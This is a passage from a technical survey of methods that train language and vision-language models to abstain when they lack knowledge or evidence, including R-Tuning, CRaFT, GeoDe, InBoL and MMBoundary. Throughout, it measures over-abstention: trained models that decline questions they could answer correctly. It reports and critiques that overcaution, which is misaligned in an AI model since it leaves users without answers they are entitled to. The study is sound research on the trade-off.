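Larger models weren't always better. Llama 3.3 70B explained 50.9% of the terms in that set, almost twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The smaller Llama was among the best of the six at declining invented concepts, but it also declined relatively many questions about common real ones, so part of its success probably comes from general caution.

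Invented concepts are a useful test only if models treat them like real but rare ones. Jung and Gonen tested this by comparing abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. The rates on invented concepts correlated strongly (0.777) with those on real concepts that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and weakly (0.306) with those on concepts that appear at least 500 times. The models also declined questions about invented and rare concepts in similar ways, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo.

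This is good evidence that PhantomBench predicts how often a model will decline questions about rare concepts. But the 64 combinations come from only eight models, so they aren't independent. The comparison also doesn't check whether the answers about rare concepts were right, and a model that declines such a question might have been able to answer it correctly.

### Errors that look like knowledge

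Suppose the station opened in 1847, but the model answers 1874 all ten times. Its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had answered 1847 every time. Sampling accuracy would expose the error, but only because it uses an answer key. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases and aim to detect only errors that vary from one sample to the next.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error *self-consistent* if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's main, wrong answer. Among the nine Qwen and Llama models they compared, larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models improve, repeated sampling misses a growing share of their remaining errors.

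The table shows how well several estimators separated Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers from each kind of error on science questions, measured by AUROC.

| Estimator | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes on the hidden states of two models | 0.94 | 0.87 |

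Semantic entropy does worse than chance on self-consistent errors, because these errors by definition don't vary, while correct answers vary a little. The probe does better, but it was trained on the same kind of questions and errors. When Tan and colleagues trained it on trivia instead, its score on self-consistent errors fell to 0.73.

A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact it knows. *HACK* (2025) looked at questions that a model could answer but got wrong under certain prompts. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Raising the certainty threshold for answering would remove few of these high-certainty errors without also removing many correct answers.

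Adding a second model helps because models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But running a second model takes more compute, and it is unlikely to help when both models have learned the same misconception from their training text.

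## R-Tuning and its successors: fine-tuning a model to say it does not know

A confidence score from sampling or a probe only helps if another program reads it and withholds the answer. Supervised fine-tuning can teach the model itself to say that it does not know. Choosing the training examples is the hard part, because a question beyond one model's knowledge may be easy for another. Researchers therefore use each model's own answers to choose which questions it should learn to decline.

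### The R-Tuning recipe

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, set out a recipe that most later work modifies, including the InBoL method for images:

1. The model answers every question in a training set once.
2. A program checks the answers against the answer key. Questions the model got right form the "certain" set, and the rest form the "uncertain" set.
3. Each training example contains the question, the correct answer and the line "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" It ends with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
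4. The model trains on both sets in the usual way.

Suppose the model gives the wrong year for the opening of a railway station. The training example then contains the right year, followed by "I am unsure". After training, the model answers each new question and then states whether it is sure. A second version trains the model to abstain outright by replacing the answer to each uncertain question with a phrase such as "It is not known". Later papers use this version for comparison.

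Zhang and colleagues trained three Llama-type models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. In some experiments they trained on one dataset and tested on subjects left out of training. In others they mixed five datasets and tested on a sixth. To score a model, they ranked its answers by confidence and computed *average precision*, which is 100 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

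| Test | R-Tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts (ParaRel), subjects seen in training | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Simple facts (ParaRel), new subjects | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU), subjects seen in training | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU), new subjects | 77.4 | 67.4 |
| HaluEval-QA, after training on five other datasets | 80.4 | 75.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that declining is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. The results for the largest model support this, but those for the smaller models are less convincing. The mixed-training experiment compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on three models and six datasets, and ordinary fine-tuning scored higher in 6 of the 18 comparisons. On WiCE, where the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.5 and R-Tuning 55.0 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

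R-Tuning can also split the training questions into certain and uncertain sets without an answer key. In one variant, the model answered each training question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers became the uncertain set. This variant beat standard R-Tuning in 8 of 12 comparisons. In all 12, it beat an ordinarily fine-tuned model that answered each test question ten times and used the agreement among its answers as its confidence. Part of the gain came from more accurate answers, but the result suggests that a model can learn in training to judge its uncertainty without repeated sampling at every question.

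R-Tuning made the largest model decline 96% to 98% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, compared with 5% to 28% for the original model. One question was about the lifespan of the "Leogoteo", an invented animal. However, these tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

With the version that replaces answers, the largest model answered 44% of the questions on ParaRel's familiar subjects and got 87% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave 38 correct and 6 wrong answers, compared with 67 and 33 after ordinary fine-tuning. Abstaining thus lost about as many correct answers as it avoided errors, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is penalized by more than roughly the credit for a correct one. On MMLU's familiar subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model answered fewer than 10% of the questions.

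### One right answer in ten, or all ten

A single attempt is a crude test of knowledge. Two other teams sampled ten answers per question. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) counted a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was right, while *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) required all ten to be right.

In the earlier example, the model gave the station's correct opening year in six of ten attempts. Yang and colleagues would train it to answer this question, while Cheng and colleagues would train it to decline. Under R-Tuning, the label depends on whether a single attempt is correct.

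Choosing such a threshold means choosing a penalty for errors. Under the scoring rule introduced earlier, a threshold of τ corresponds to a penalty of τ/(1 − τ). A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a penalty of about 0.11, which is appropriate only if errors are almost harmless. A threshold of 1 makes sense only if no number of correct answers could make up for one error.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on 8,000 trivia questions and compared several ways of writing the examples:

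- *Absolute* gives a correct answer to known questions and an apology to unknown ones.
- *Confidence* also puts a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that", or a percentage, before the answers to known questions.
- *Multisample* uses all ten sampled answers as separate examples and replaces only the wrong ones with an apology.

The results come from comparing each model before and after training. The *over-conservativeness score* is how often the trained model declines questions that the original model answered correctly. It measures over-abstention more directly than the survey score of the same name. The *prudence score* is how often the trained model declines questions that neither version answers correctly. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter model on trivia questions.

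| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits declining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The accuracy column understates the loss, because it also counts replies that say the model does not know but contain the right answer. Even so, the examples with graded confidence seem to improve the model's judgement as well as its caution. In a test asking who wrote recent scientific papers, which the model could not have known, Absolute declined 34% of questions and Confidence with percentages declined 87%. On easy questions that the original model had answered correctly, Confidence declined 5.1% and Absolute declined 8.0%.

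The skill carried over poorly to multiple-choice questions. After training on trivia, the Multisample model scored only 9.5% for prudence on MMLU. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the training data raised this to 79%, but over-conservativeness rose from 4% to 45% and accuracy fell from 50% to 34%. A few hundred examples made the model decline without teaching it when to do so.

### What the strict threshold costs

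Cheng and colleagues sorted the results of their training into four "knowledge quadrants". They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on trivia and tested it on 11,313 new questions. The model knew the answers to 45.1% of them by their strict standard.

| Quadrant | What the model does | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Answers correctly | 28.6% |
| Known unknowns | Declines a question labelled unknown | 46.2% |
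| Unknown knowns | Declines a question labelled known | 19.2% |
| Unknown unknowns | Answers wrongly | 6.0% |

Wrong answers became rare, but the model declined 43% of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. It probably lost more correct answers than this figure shows, because the strict threshold labels a question unknown even if the model would get it right nine times in ten, and declining that question counts as a success.

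Preference optimization recovered many of these answers. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on half of the data, then used its responses to the other half to build preference pairs. The pairs favored a correct answer over "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer for unknown ones. Correct answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3%, while abstentions on unknown questions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. The sum of the two, which the researchers call the truthful rate, rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries the model had not trained on, the same method lowered this rate from 69.9% to 66.5%. Preference optimization therefore made the model answer more often, which helped on trivia but hurt on harder questions.

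The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning with thresholds from 0.1 to 1. As the threshold rose, the model declined more questions and gave fewer correct answers, while the truthful rate went up. Yang and colleagues' model also became more cautious when they raised their threshold. To avoid retraining for each threshold, Cheng and colleagues trained one model on the labels for all the thresholds, with a number in the prompt that indicated how readily to answer. Changing the number had much the same effect as training a separate model for each threshold. Moon tested small models without such training, and they barely responded to a stated threshold.

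Llama 2 did badly when trained on labels based on Baichuan2's answers. Its correct answers fell to 8.9%, and it declined 36.4% of all questions despite knowing the answers. Because Baichuan2 knew less, its labels also contained more examples of declining. The experiment can't separate the effect of mismatched knowledge from the effect of the larger share of "I don't know" labels.

### Why the training overshoots

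*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces over-abstention to two conflicts in the training data.

In a *static conflict*, nearly identical questions have opposite labels. Suppose a model correctly dates one village station but misdates another. The two questions produce similar hidden states, but training teaches the model to answer one and decline the other. To look for such pairs, the researchers matched each question labelled "I don't know" with the known question whose hidden state was most similar. For several combinations of model and dataset, a substantial share of these pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

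A conflict of this kind could equally make a model answer too often. Which error results probably depends on the mix of labels. Zhu and colleagues trained on four "I don't know" examples for every known question, so where the two kinds are hard to tell apart, declining is usually more likely to match the label.

In a *dynamic conflict*, the model's knowledge changes while the labels stay fixed. Fine-tuning can help a model retrieve facts it failed to produce before, but the labels still train it to decline those questions. To measure this, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B "rehearsal" training on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty. On MMLU questions where the model had given the right option a probability below 50%, that probability rose in up to 69% of cases. On TriviaQA, where they measured the share of correct answers among ten samples, only 12% to 23% of the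 questions it had been weak on improved. The MMLU figure counts even tiny increases, so it doesn't mean the model had learned to answer 69% of those questions.

Their remedy, called CRaFT, filters the training data before the real fine-tuning:

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity among ten sampled answers.
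2. Run the rehearsal training and measure again. Discard the unknown questions on which the model has improved.
3. Keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest.
4. Fine-tune the original model on what remains.

The table compares CRaFT with R-Tuning's labels on Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of wrong answers. The model trained on MMLU for the first two rows and on TriviaQA for the last two.

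| Test | Original model | R-Tuning labels | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| ARC (science exam questions) | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

These figures don't support Zhu and colleagues' claim that CRaFT cures over-abstention. Across this model and an older one, CRaFT gave fewer correct answers than R-Tuning in seven of eight comparisons. It mostly removed more errors. On MMLU, correct answers fell by 10.6 points and errors by 12, which is a net gain if the penalty for an error is above about 0.9.

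The researchers' own metric, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, favours this exchange. It equals the share of correct answers minus a penalty times the share of wrong ones, where the penalty is the original model's ratio of correct to wrong answers. For Llama 3 on MMLU, the penalty is about 2, which gives CRaFT a score of 34.0 and R-Tuning 20.4. With a penalty of 0.5, R-Tuning would score higher.

The evidence for the two causes is also mixed. On MMLU, Llama 3 did better with both filters than with either alone. On TriviaQA, the certainty filter without the rehearsal step scored 12.8, below R-Tuning's 18.8.

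### Purging the gray zone

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, look for unreliable labels in the model's hidden states. A lucky guess puts a question in the known set, and a badly formatted answer can put one in the unknown set. When the researchers plotted the hidden states of known and unknown questions, the two groups overlapped heavily in the middle, and they named this region the gray zone. Their method, GeoDe, removes it from the training data:

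1. The model answers 10,000 trivia questions, and a program sorts them into known and unknown.
2. A probe learns to separate the two groups. It uses the hidden state at the last token of the question or, in another version, at the end of the model's answer.
3. The probe places every remaining training question on one side of a boundary. For a hidden state x, the signed distance from this boundary, d(x) = (w · x + b)/|w|, works like the probe score described earlier, but the probe learns w and b in training.
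4. GeoDe keeps the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary, on either side, and discards the rest.
5. Questions on the positive side keep their correct answers. On the negative side, "I don't know" replaces the answer.
6. The model trains on these examples.

Suppose the cut-off distance is 1. A question at 2.2 keeps its answer, a question at −1.3 becomes an example of declining, and a question at 0.3 is discarded. The labels in the final step come from the probe, regardless of whether the model answers the questions correctly.

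If the probe wrongly places a question on the positive side, the model trains on an answer it doesn't know, a risk the researchers don't test. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on correct answers, whether or not it knew them, cut its accuracy on 1,000 easy questions from 100% to 88%, perhaps because the training taught it to guess.

An and colleagues measured *reliability*, the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, so a low score on either pulls it down. The first is high if the trained model still correctly answers the questions the original model got right and gives few wrong answers. The second is high if the trained model declines the questions the original model got wrong and few others. The table shows results for the version that reads the hidden state before the answer. All training questions came from TriviaQA.

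| Test | Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3-8B, GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 63.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 30.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

GeoDe is ahead in every row, although by less than one point in two of the Qwen3 comparisons. For Llama 3 on science questions, nearly all of the gain came from better answers, with the F1 score for answering rising from 69.9 to 81.9. This improvement is consistent with noisy labels having caused over-abstention.

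Further tests support the idea that distance from the boundary matters. Training Qwen3 on the quarter of TriviaQA questions farthest from the boundary gave a reliability of 77.6, compared with 74.6 for a middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest. On the tenth of questions closest to the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than guessing. Keeping too little data also lowered reliability, which fell to 68.1 with only the farthest 6.25% of questions.

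A simpler filter gave similar results. When the researchers trained Qwen3 only on questions it had answered correctly in all ten attempts or wrongly in all ten, it scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, between the two versions of GeoDe (77.6 and 75.6). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from dropping doubtful questions, however they are identified.

A model can also score higher on reliability while giving fewer correct answers. In another experiment, the models received a passage containing the answer along with each question. R-Tuning gave 61.0% correct and 11.8% wrong answers, while the better version of GeoDe gave 55.8% and 9.2%. GeoDe's reliability was higher, at 69.3 compared with 63.7, but it lost two correct answers for every error it avoided. When the researchers added a distracting passage, that version of GeoDe gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning.

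An and colleagues also varied the mix of labels in a training set of 20,000 questions. A larger share of known questions led to more correct answers but also more wrong ones. They tested only short answers and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well GeoDe works on larger models.

### Does a model have a fixed set of known questions?

All of these methods assume that one can sort questions into those a model knows and those it doesn't. The results can vary widely depending on who does the sorting. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gets 69% of trivia questions right in the tests by Yang and colleagues and 54% in those by Zhu and colleagues, while Cheng and colleagues label 45% as known. The three teams used much the same questions but different prompts, grading methods and standards.

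Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time, so R-Tuning would label a quarter of its guesses "I am sure". If the same model guesses ten times, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one right answer, enough to pass the 0.1 threshold.

The wording and context of a question matter too. Yang and colleagues note that just rephrasing a question can make a model fail where it would otherwise succeed. In one example, An and colleagues asked Qwen3 where the Latin language came from. From the question alone, the probe estimated a 61% chance that the model knew the answer. The estimate fell to 46% after a passage that contained the answer, then rose to 72% after a second, unhelpful passage. The model then gave a wrong answer.

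A weaker version of the assumption is better supported, namely that some questions are reliably easy for a model and others reliably hard. Training on only these two groups works better than training on all questions. The model gets the remaining questions right some of the time, and whether it should answer them depends on how serious an error would be. Labelling them "known" or "unknown" therefore builds in a judgement about the stakes that may not suit the person who later asks the question.

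## InBoL: training one model on both boundaries

R-Tuning and its successors sort questions by what a text-only model knows. A model that takes images should also decline questions that the image doesn't contain enough information to answer. *Drawing the Line*, a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, presents the Information Boundary-aware Learning Framework (InBoL), which trains a single model to decline both these questions and those beyond its knowledge.

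### Three types of question

InBoL uses three types of question, matching the three about the railway station photograph. The model should answer *known questions* (the time on the clock). It should decline *unknown questions* (the opening year), which lie beyond its intrinsic boundary, and *unanswerable questions* (the train behind the photographer), which lie beyond the extrinsic boundary.

Wang and colleagues separate known from unknown questions by sampling the model's answers to each question repeatedly and taking the share that are correct as its confidence. Questions with confidence above 0.8 count as known, those below 0.2 count as unknown, and the rest form a middle group.

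This avoids some of the problems with a single threshold. Under the scoring rule from the background section, a model that is 80% sure should answer at any penalty below 4, and a model that is 20% sure should decline at any penalty above 0.25, so the labels "known" and "unknown" are right for a wide range of penalties. The middle group contains the questions where the best choice depends most on how much harm an error does.

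Sampling does not produce unanswerable questions, so the pipeline makes them in two ways. First, it pairs questions with the wrong images, for example by asking what time the clock shows next to a photograph of a beach. This is easy to do, but a model could learn to spot such pairs just by checking whether the object in the question appears in the picture. That check would not help with the question about the train, which fits a photograph of a station. The pipeline therefore also uses GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to write questions that a given picture can't answer. It then filters these questions to remove ones that may be answerable, because training on them would teach the model to withhold good answers.

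### Fine-tuning and weighted preferences

Wang and colleagues compare two ways of training on this data. *IDK-IT* ("I don't know" instruction tuning) uses the same kind of supervised fine-tuning as R-Tuning. It trains the model on correct answers to questions the model knows and refusals for questions beyond either boundary.

*CA-DPO*, or confidence-aware direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of responses. In ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), each response y to a question x gets a score that measures how much more likely training has made it:

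s(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β is a constant. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is −log σ(s(w) − s(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls as s(w) increases relative to s(l).

CA-DPO uses two such pairs for each question in the middle group and weights them by the model's confidence c:

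L = −c log σ(s(correct) − s(wrong)) − (1 − c) log σ(s(refusal) − s(wrong))

Suppose the model answers correctly in six of ten samples. The pair that prefers the correct answer to a wrong one then has a weight of 0.6, and the pair that prefers a refusal to a wrong answer has a weight of 0.4. Before training, all three scores are 0, so the loss is 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.693. At that point, the loss pushes the correct answer's score up with a strength of 0.3, the refusal's up with a strength of 0.2, and the wrong answer's down with a strength of 0.5.

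Neither pair compares the correct answer with the refusal, so the loss changes little depending on which one scores higher. If training moves the scores to 1 for the correct answer, 0 for the refusal and −1 for the wrong answer, the loss is 0.20. Swapping the scores of the correct answer and the refusal gives a loss of 0.24, and raising both to 0.5 gives 0.20 again. Whether the model answers or declines therefore depends largely on how likely each response was before training and on what the model learns from other questions.

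When a model would answer a question correctly 60% of the time, answering is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is below 1.5. The loss contains no such penalty, so a developer can't use it to make a tool for medicine labels more cautious than one for holiday photographs. But it also doesn't force a 60% question into the "known" or "unknown" group.

### The trust score

To judge the results, Wang and colleagues define a trust score:

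trust score = 2 × accuracy + refusal rate − 1

This equals the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule from the background section with a penalty of 1. A model that declines everything scores 0, and so does a model that answers everything and is right half the time.

A penalty of 1 is too low for medicine labels, for example. To find the penalties at which a method is worthwhile, we have to look separately at the correct answers it loses and the errors it avoids.

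### What the two methods cost

Wang and colleagues applied both methods to LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023. Their test sets include A-OKVQA, GQA (questions about objects in everyday photographs and how they relate) and MMMU (university-level exam questions with images). They also include VizWiz and BeyondVisQA, whose questions ask for information the picture does not show.

The downside of declining is clearest on A-OKVQA. The table compares the trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with the original, in percentage points of all questions.

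| Method | Correct answers given up | Errors avoided | Increase in refusals | Pays if the penalty exceeds | Change in trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK-IT | 23.1 | 13.2 | 36.3 | 1.75 | −9.9 |
| CA-DPO | 6.3 | 11.3 | 17.6 | 0.56 | +5.0 |

The break-even penalty is the number of correct answers given up for each error avoided. For IDK-IT it is about 1.75, so the fine-tuning is worthwhile only if one error does more harm than about 1.75 correct answers do good. The model scored better on Wang and colleagues' own measure before this fine-tuning. CA-DPO avoids nearly as many errors and gives up only about a quarter as many correct answers.

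IDK-IT avoids 1.9 more points of error than CA-DPO but gives up 16.8 more points of correct answers. It is the better choice only for a developer who considers one error worse than losing about 8.8 correct answers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that InBoL greatly improves refusals without noticeably reducing the model's helpfulness. On A-OKVQA, that conclusion fits CA-DPO but not IDK-IT. A test with only unanswerable questions would not show this difference.

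### The same refusal for both boundaries

Wang and colleagues trained a probe on the model's hidden states, and it could distinguish questions for which the image lacked evidence from questions for which the model lacked knowledge. However, the trained model's refusals don't explain which is missing.

In principle, a developer could run the probe alongside the model and add a suitable message to each refusal. But the two groups of questions were made differently, because the pipeline builds the unanswerable ones by swapping images or asking GPT-4o to write them. The probe may partly detect signs of this, such as a picture unrelated to the question. It would have to pass a test on real users' photographs before anyone relied on it to tell users that their camera was pointing the wrong way.

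### MMBoundary: confidence in every sentence

A refusal that covers the whole answer can't show where the model went wrong. *MMBoundary* (He, Polisetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that mistakes a drum for a shield. The rest of its reasoning follows logically from the mistake, so the model reports high confidence in a wrong conclusion. The paper's method trains a model to state its confidence after each sentence, in phrases such as "but I can't confirm this" or "with no doubts at all".

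The first stage of training needs a confidence label for every sentence. He and colleagues compute it from four signals:

- the average log probability of the sentence's tokens;
- the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is high if many tokens seemed possible;
- TokenSAR, which resembles the log probability but gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning;
- CLIPScore, which measures how well the sentence matches the image.

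Each sentence's uncertainty score U is a weighted average of the signals. Sentences are sorted into five confidence levels using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of U over the dataset. Level 5, full confidence, covers scores below μ − σ. Level 4 extends from there to μ + σ, level 3 to μ + 2σ, level 2 to μ + 3σ, and level 1 covers the rest. If μ is 0.3 and σ is 0.1, a sentence with a score of 0.55 is at level 2, and the program adds a phrase such as "it might not be right". The model learns to write such phrases through supervised fine-tuning.

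These levels are relative. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 84% of sentences would be at level 4 or 5, however many of them were false. The second stage therefore uses reinforcement learning to tie the phrases to the facts. GPT-4o writes a reference chain of reasoning for each training question, split into what the picture shows and what follows from it, and each response earns three rewards:

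1. A reward for the share of its sentences that match the reference chain.
2. A calibration reward, 1 − 2(correct − stated)², averaged over the sentences. "Correct" is 1 or 0, and "stated" is the confidence expressed on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. A self-calibration reward, 1 − 2(internal − stated)², which uses the model's internal confidence from the first stage.

A true sentence stated with a confidence of 0.75 earns a calibration reward of 0.875, and a false one earns −0.125. The self-calibration reward can teach the model to overstate its confidence. If the model's internal confidence is 0.9 for a set of sentences but only half are true, the calibration reward alone is highest, on average, at a stated confidence of 0.5. With both rewards weighted equally, the best value is 0.7. In practice, the self-calibration reward seems to have helped more than it hurt. Without it, calibration was worse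 on all three test sets, although accuracy on A-OKVQA rose from 83.5% to 85.7%.

The next table shows results for LLaVA-NeXT 7B. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. SaySelf trains the model to give one confidence for its whole response. RCE has the model rate each sentence only after finishing the response. CulturalVQA, which asks about cultures around the world, was not in the training data.

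| Method | A-OKVQA: ECE / accuracy | ScienceVQA: ECE / accuracy | CulturalVQA: ECE / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaySelf | 0.345 / 73.4% | 0.386 / 63.3% | 0.375 / 41.7% |
| RCE | 0.361 / 78.8% | 0.413 / 67.1% | 0.408 / 41.2% |
| MMBoundary, first stage only | 0.392 / 76.8% | 0.419 / 66.3% | 0.408 / 41.9% |
| MMBoundary | 0.316 / 83.5% | 0.354 / 70.3% | 0.337 / 44.8% |

MMBoundary beats both alternatives on every measure. The comparison with RCE suggests that stating doubt while reasoning helps the model correct itself, which it can no longer do once the response is complete.

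The remaining error is large, with an ECE of 0.316 on A-OKVQA. Only 16.5% of the answers on that dataset were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.165 of the ECE. At least 0.151 must come from answers that were right more often than the stated confidence implied. If a developer made the system abstain whenever it expressed doubt, many of the answers it withheld would probably be correct.

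He and colleagues also report an error measure for individual sentences, on which MMBoundary improves by 7.5 points on average over the best alternative on A-OKVQA and ScienceVQA. This figure is hard to interpret because the measure can reward overconfidence. It averages the absolute difference between correctness (1 or 0) and stated confidence. If 70% of a model's sentences are true, stating a confidence of 0.7 every time gives an error of 0.42, while claiming certainty every time gives an error of only 0.30.

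MMBoundary deals mainly with the intrinsic boundary. It trains the model to express doubt but not to decline, and its training questions come with answers. CLIPScore can detect a sentence that misdescribes the picture, such as one that mentions a shield when the picture shows a drum. But "the platform is empty" matches the station photograph well, even though it does not answer whether a train is waiting behind the photographer.

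### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

Instead of rating every sentence, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, have the model describe the image, state its confidence in the description, reason about the question and state its confidence in the reasoning. The harmonic mean of the two scores gives the overall confidence:

overall = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

If visual confidence is 0.2 and reasoning confidence is 0.9, the overall confidence is 0.33. An ordinary average would be 0.55, so this method keeps high confidence in the reasoning from making up for low visual confidence.

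Training datasets rarely record whether a model perceived an image correctly, so Xiao and colleagues estimate the model's visual certainty by hiding 80% of the image and measuring how much its predictions for its own description change. A large change combined with low entropy counts as high certainty. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for stating a visual confidence close to this estimate, for answering correctly, and for stating an overall confidence that matches whether its answer is correct.

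On 13 sets of questions, this training lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.421 to 0.098. The best competing method reached 0.167. Average accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%, but the best competing method reached 70.4%, so most of that gain doesn't depend on splitting the confidence. On MMMU-Pro, which requires knowledge of many academic subjects, ECE was still 0.335, almost the same as the best competing method's 0.340. The method seems to help least on this set, where gaps in knowledge probably matter more than on the others.

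In principle, a user could use the two scores to decide whether to retake the photograph or find a stronger model. But visual certainty here measures how much the model's description depends on the image, and Kim and colleagues found that a model can depend heavily on an image that doesn't contain the answer. Their experiment used an older model and a different kind of mask, but the same problem could arise here. A model may be rightly certain about everything visible on the platform and still have no evidence about the train. VL-Calibration also always gives an answer, so whoever reads the scores has to decide whether to abstain.

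### Successors that train on one boundary

Of these successors, *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar to InBoL, but it leaves out InBoL's unanswerable questions. Its dataset, Visual-Idk, is built from questions that require knowledge of the thing pictured. Another model first removes unclear images and questions that only require reading text. The target model then answers each remaining question ten times, and a question counts as known if at least 70% of the answers are right. InBoL also covers gaps in knowledge, although Song and colleagues describe it as limited to questions that are "unanswerable by nature".

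InBoL trained LLaVA-1.5 on 20,000 questions and compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and two related methods, CPO and ORPO. For known questions, the preference pairs rank a correct answer above a refusal, a comparison that CA-DPO leaves out for its middle group. For unknown questions, they rank a refusal above a wrong answer.

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 test questions, 40% of them unknown. The last two columns show results with a prompt that allowed the model to say "I don't know" and gave two examples. All figures are percentages of the whole test set.

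| Training | Correct | Unknown questions declined | Correct, with prompt | Unknown questions declined, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 45.5 | 12.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.4 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 36.8 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 42.8 | 24.5 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 40.0 | 26.5 |

As with InBoL, supervised fine-tuning produced the most refusals and lost the most correct answers. Without the prompt, ORPO did not reduce accuracy, but the model still declined only about a third of the unknown questions. A break-even calculation like the one for A-OKVQA isn't possible from these figures, because the paper's measures combine wrong answers with refusals of known questions, and a declined "unknown" question may be one the model gets right six times in ten.

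Song and colleagues also measured how readily the model would say "I don't know". After ORPO, the average log probability of the refusal's tokens rose by 0.17 on unknown questions (from −0.80 to −0.63) and by 0.12 on known questions (from −0.88 to −0.76). They take the rise on unknown questions as proof that the model has learned where its knowledge ends. Since the rise on known questions was almost as large, most of the change was a general shift towards declining, with a small improvement in telling the two groups apart.

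Unanswerable questions from VizWiz were used to test whether training on gaps in knowledge carries over to missing evidence. The fine-tuned model declined 95.6% of them, compared with 84.3% for the original model when the prompt allowed it to decline, and 82.8% for the model trained with DPO. Because every question in this test calls for a refusal, the gain from fine-tuning could reflect greater caution in general, as the main results would lead us to expect.

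The medical test is harder to defend because it counts only refusals as truthful, even though its questions, taken from PMC-VQA, have correct answers. CPO scored best with 93.9%, but a model that read the scans correctly would have scored 0.

*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning without boundary labels. The model answers each question eight times during training. If most of the answers are wrong, replying "I am not sure" earns a reward. If the question counts as answerable, the same reply incurs a penalty. This avoids having to build unanswerable questions, but the reward does not distinguish a clock that is too blurred for this model to read from one that is outside the frame.

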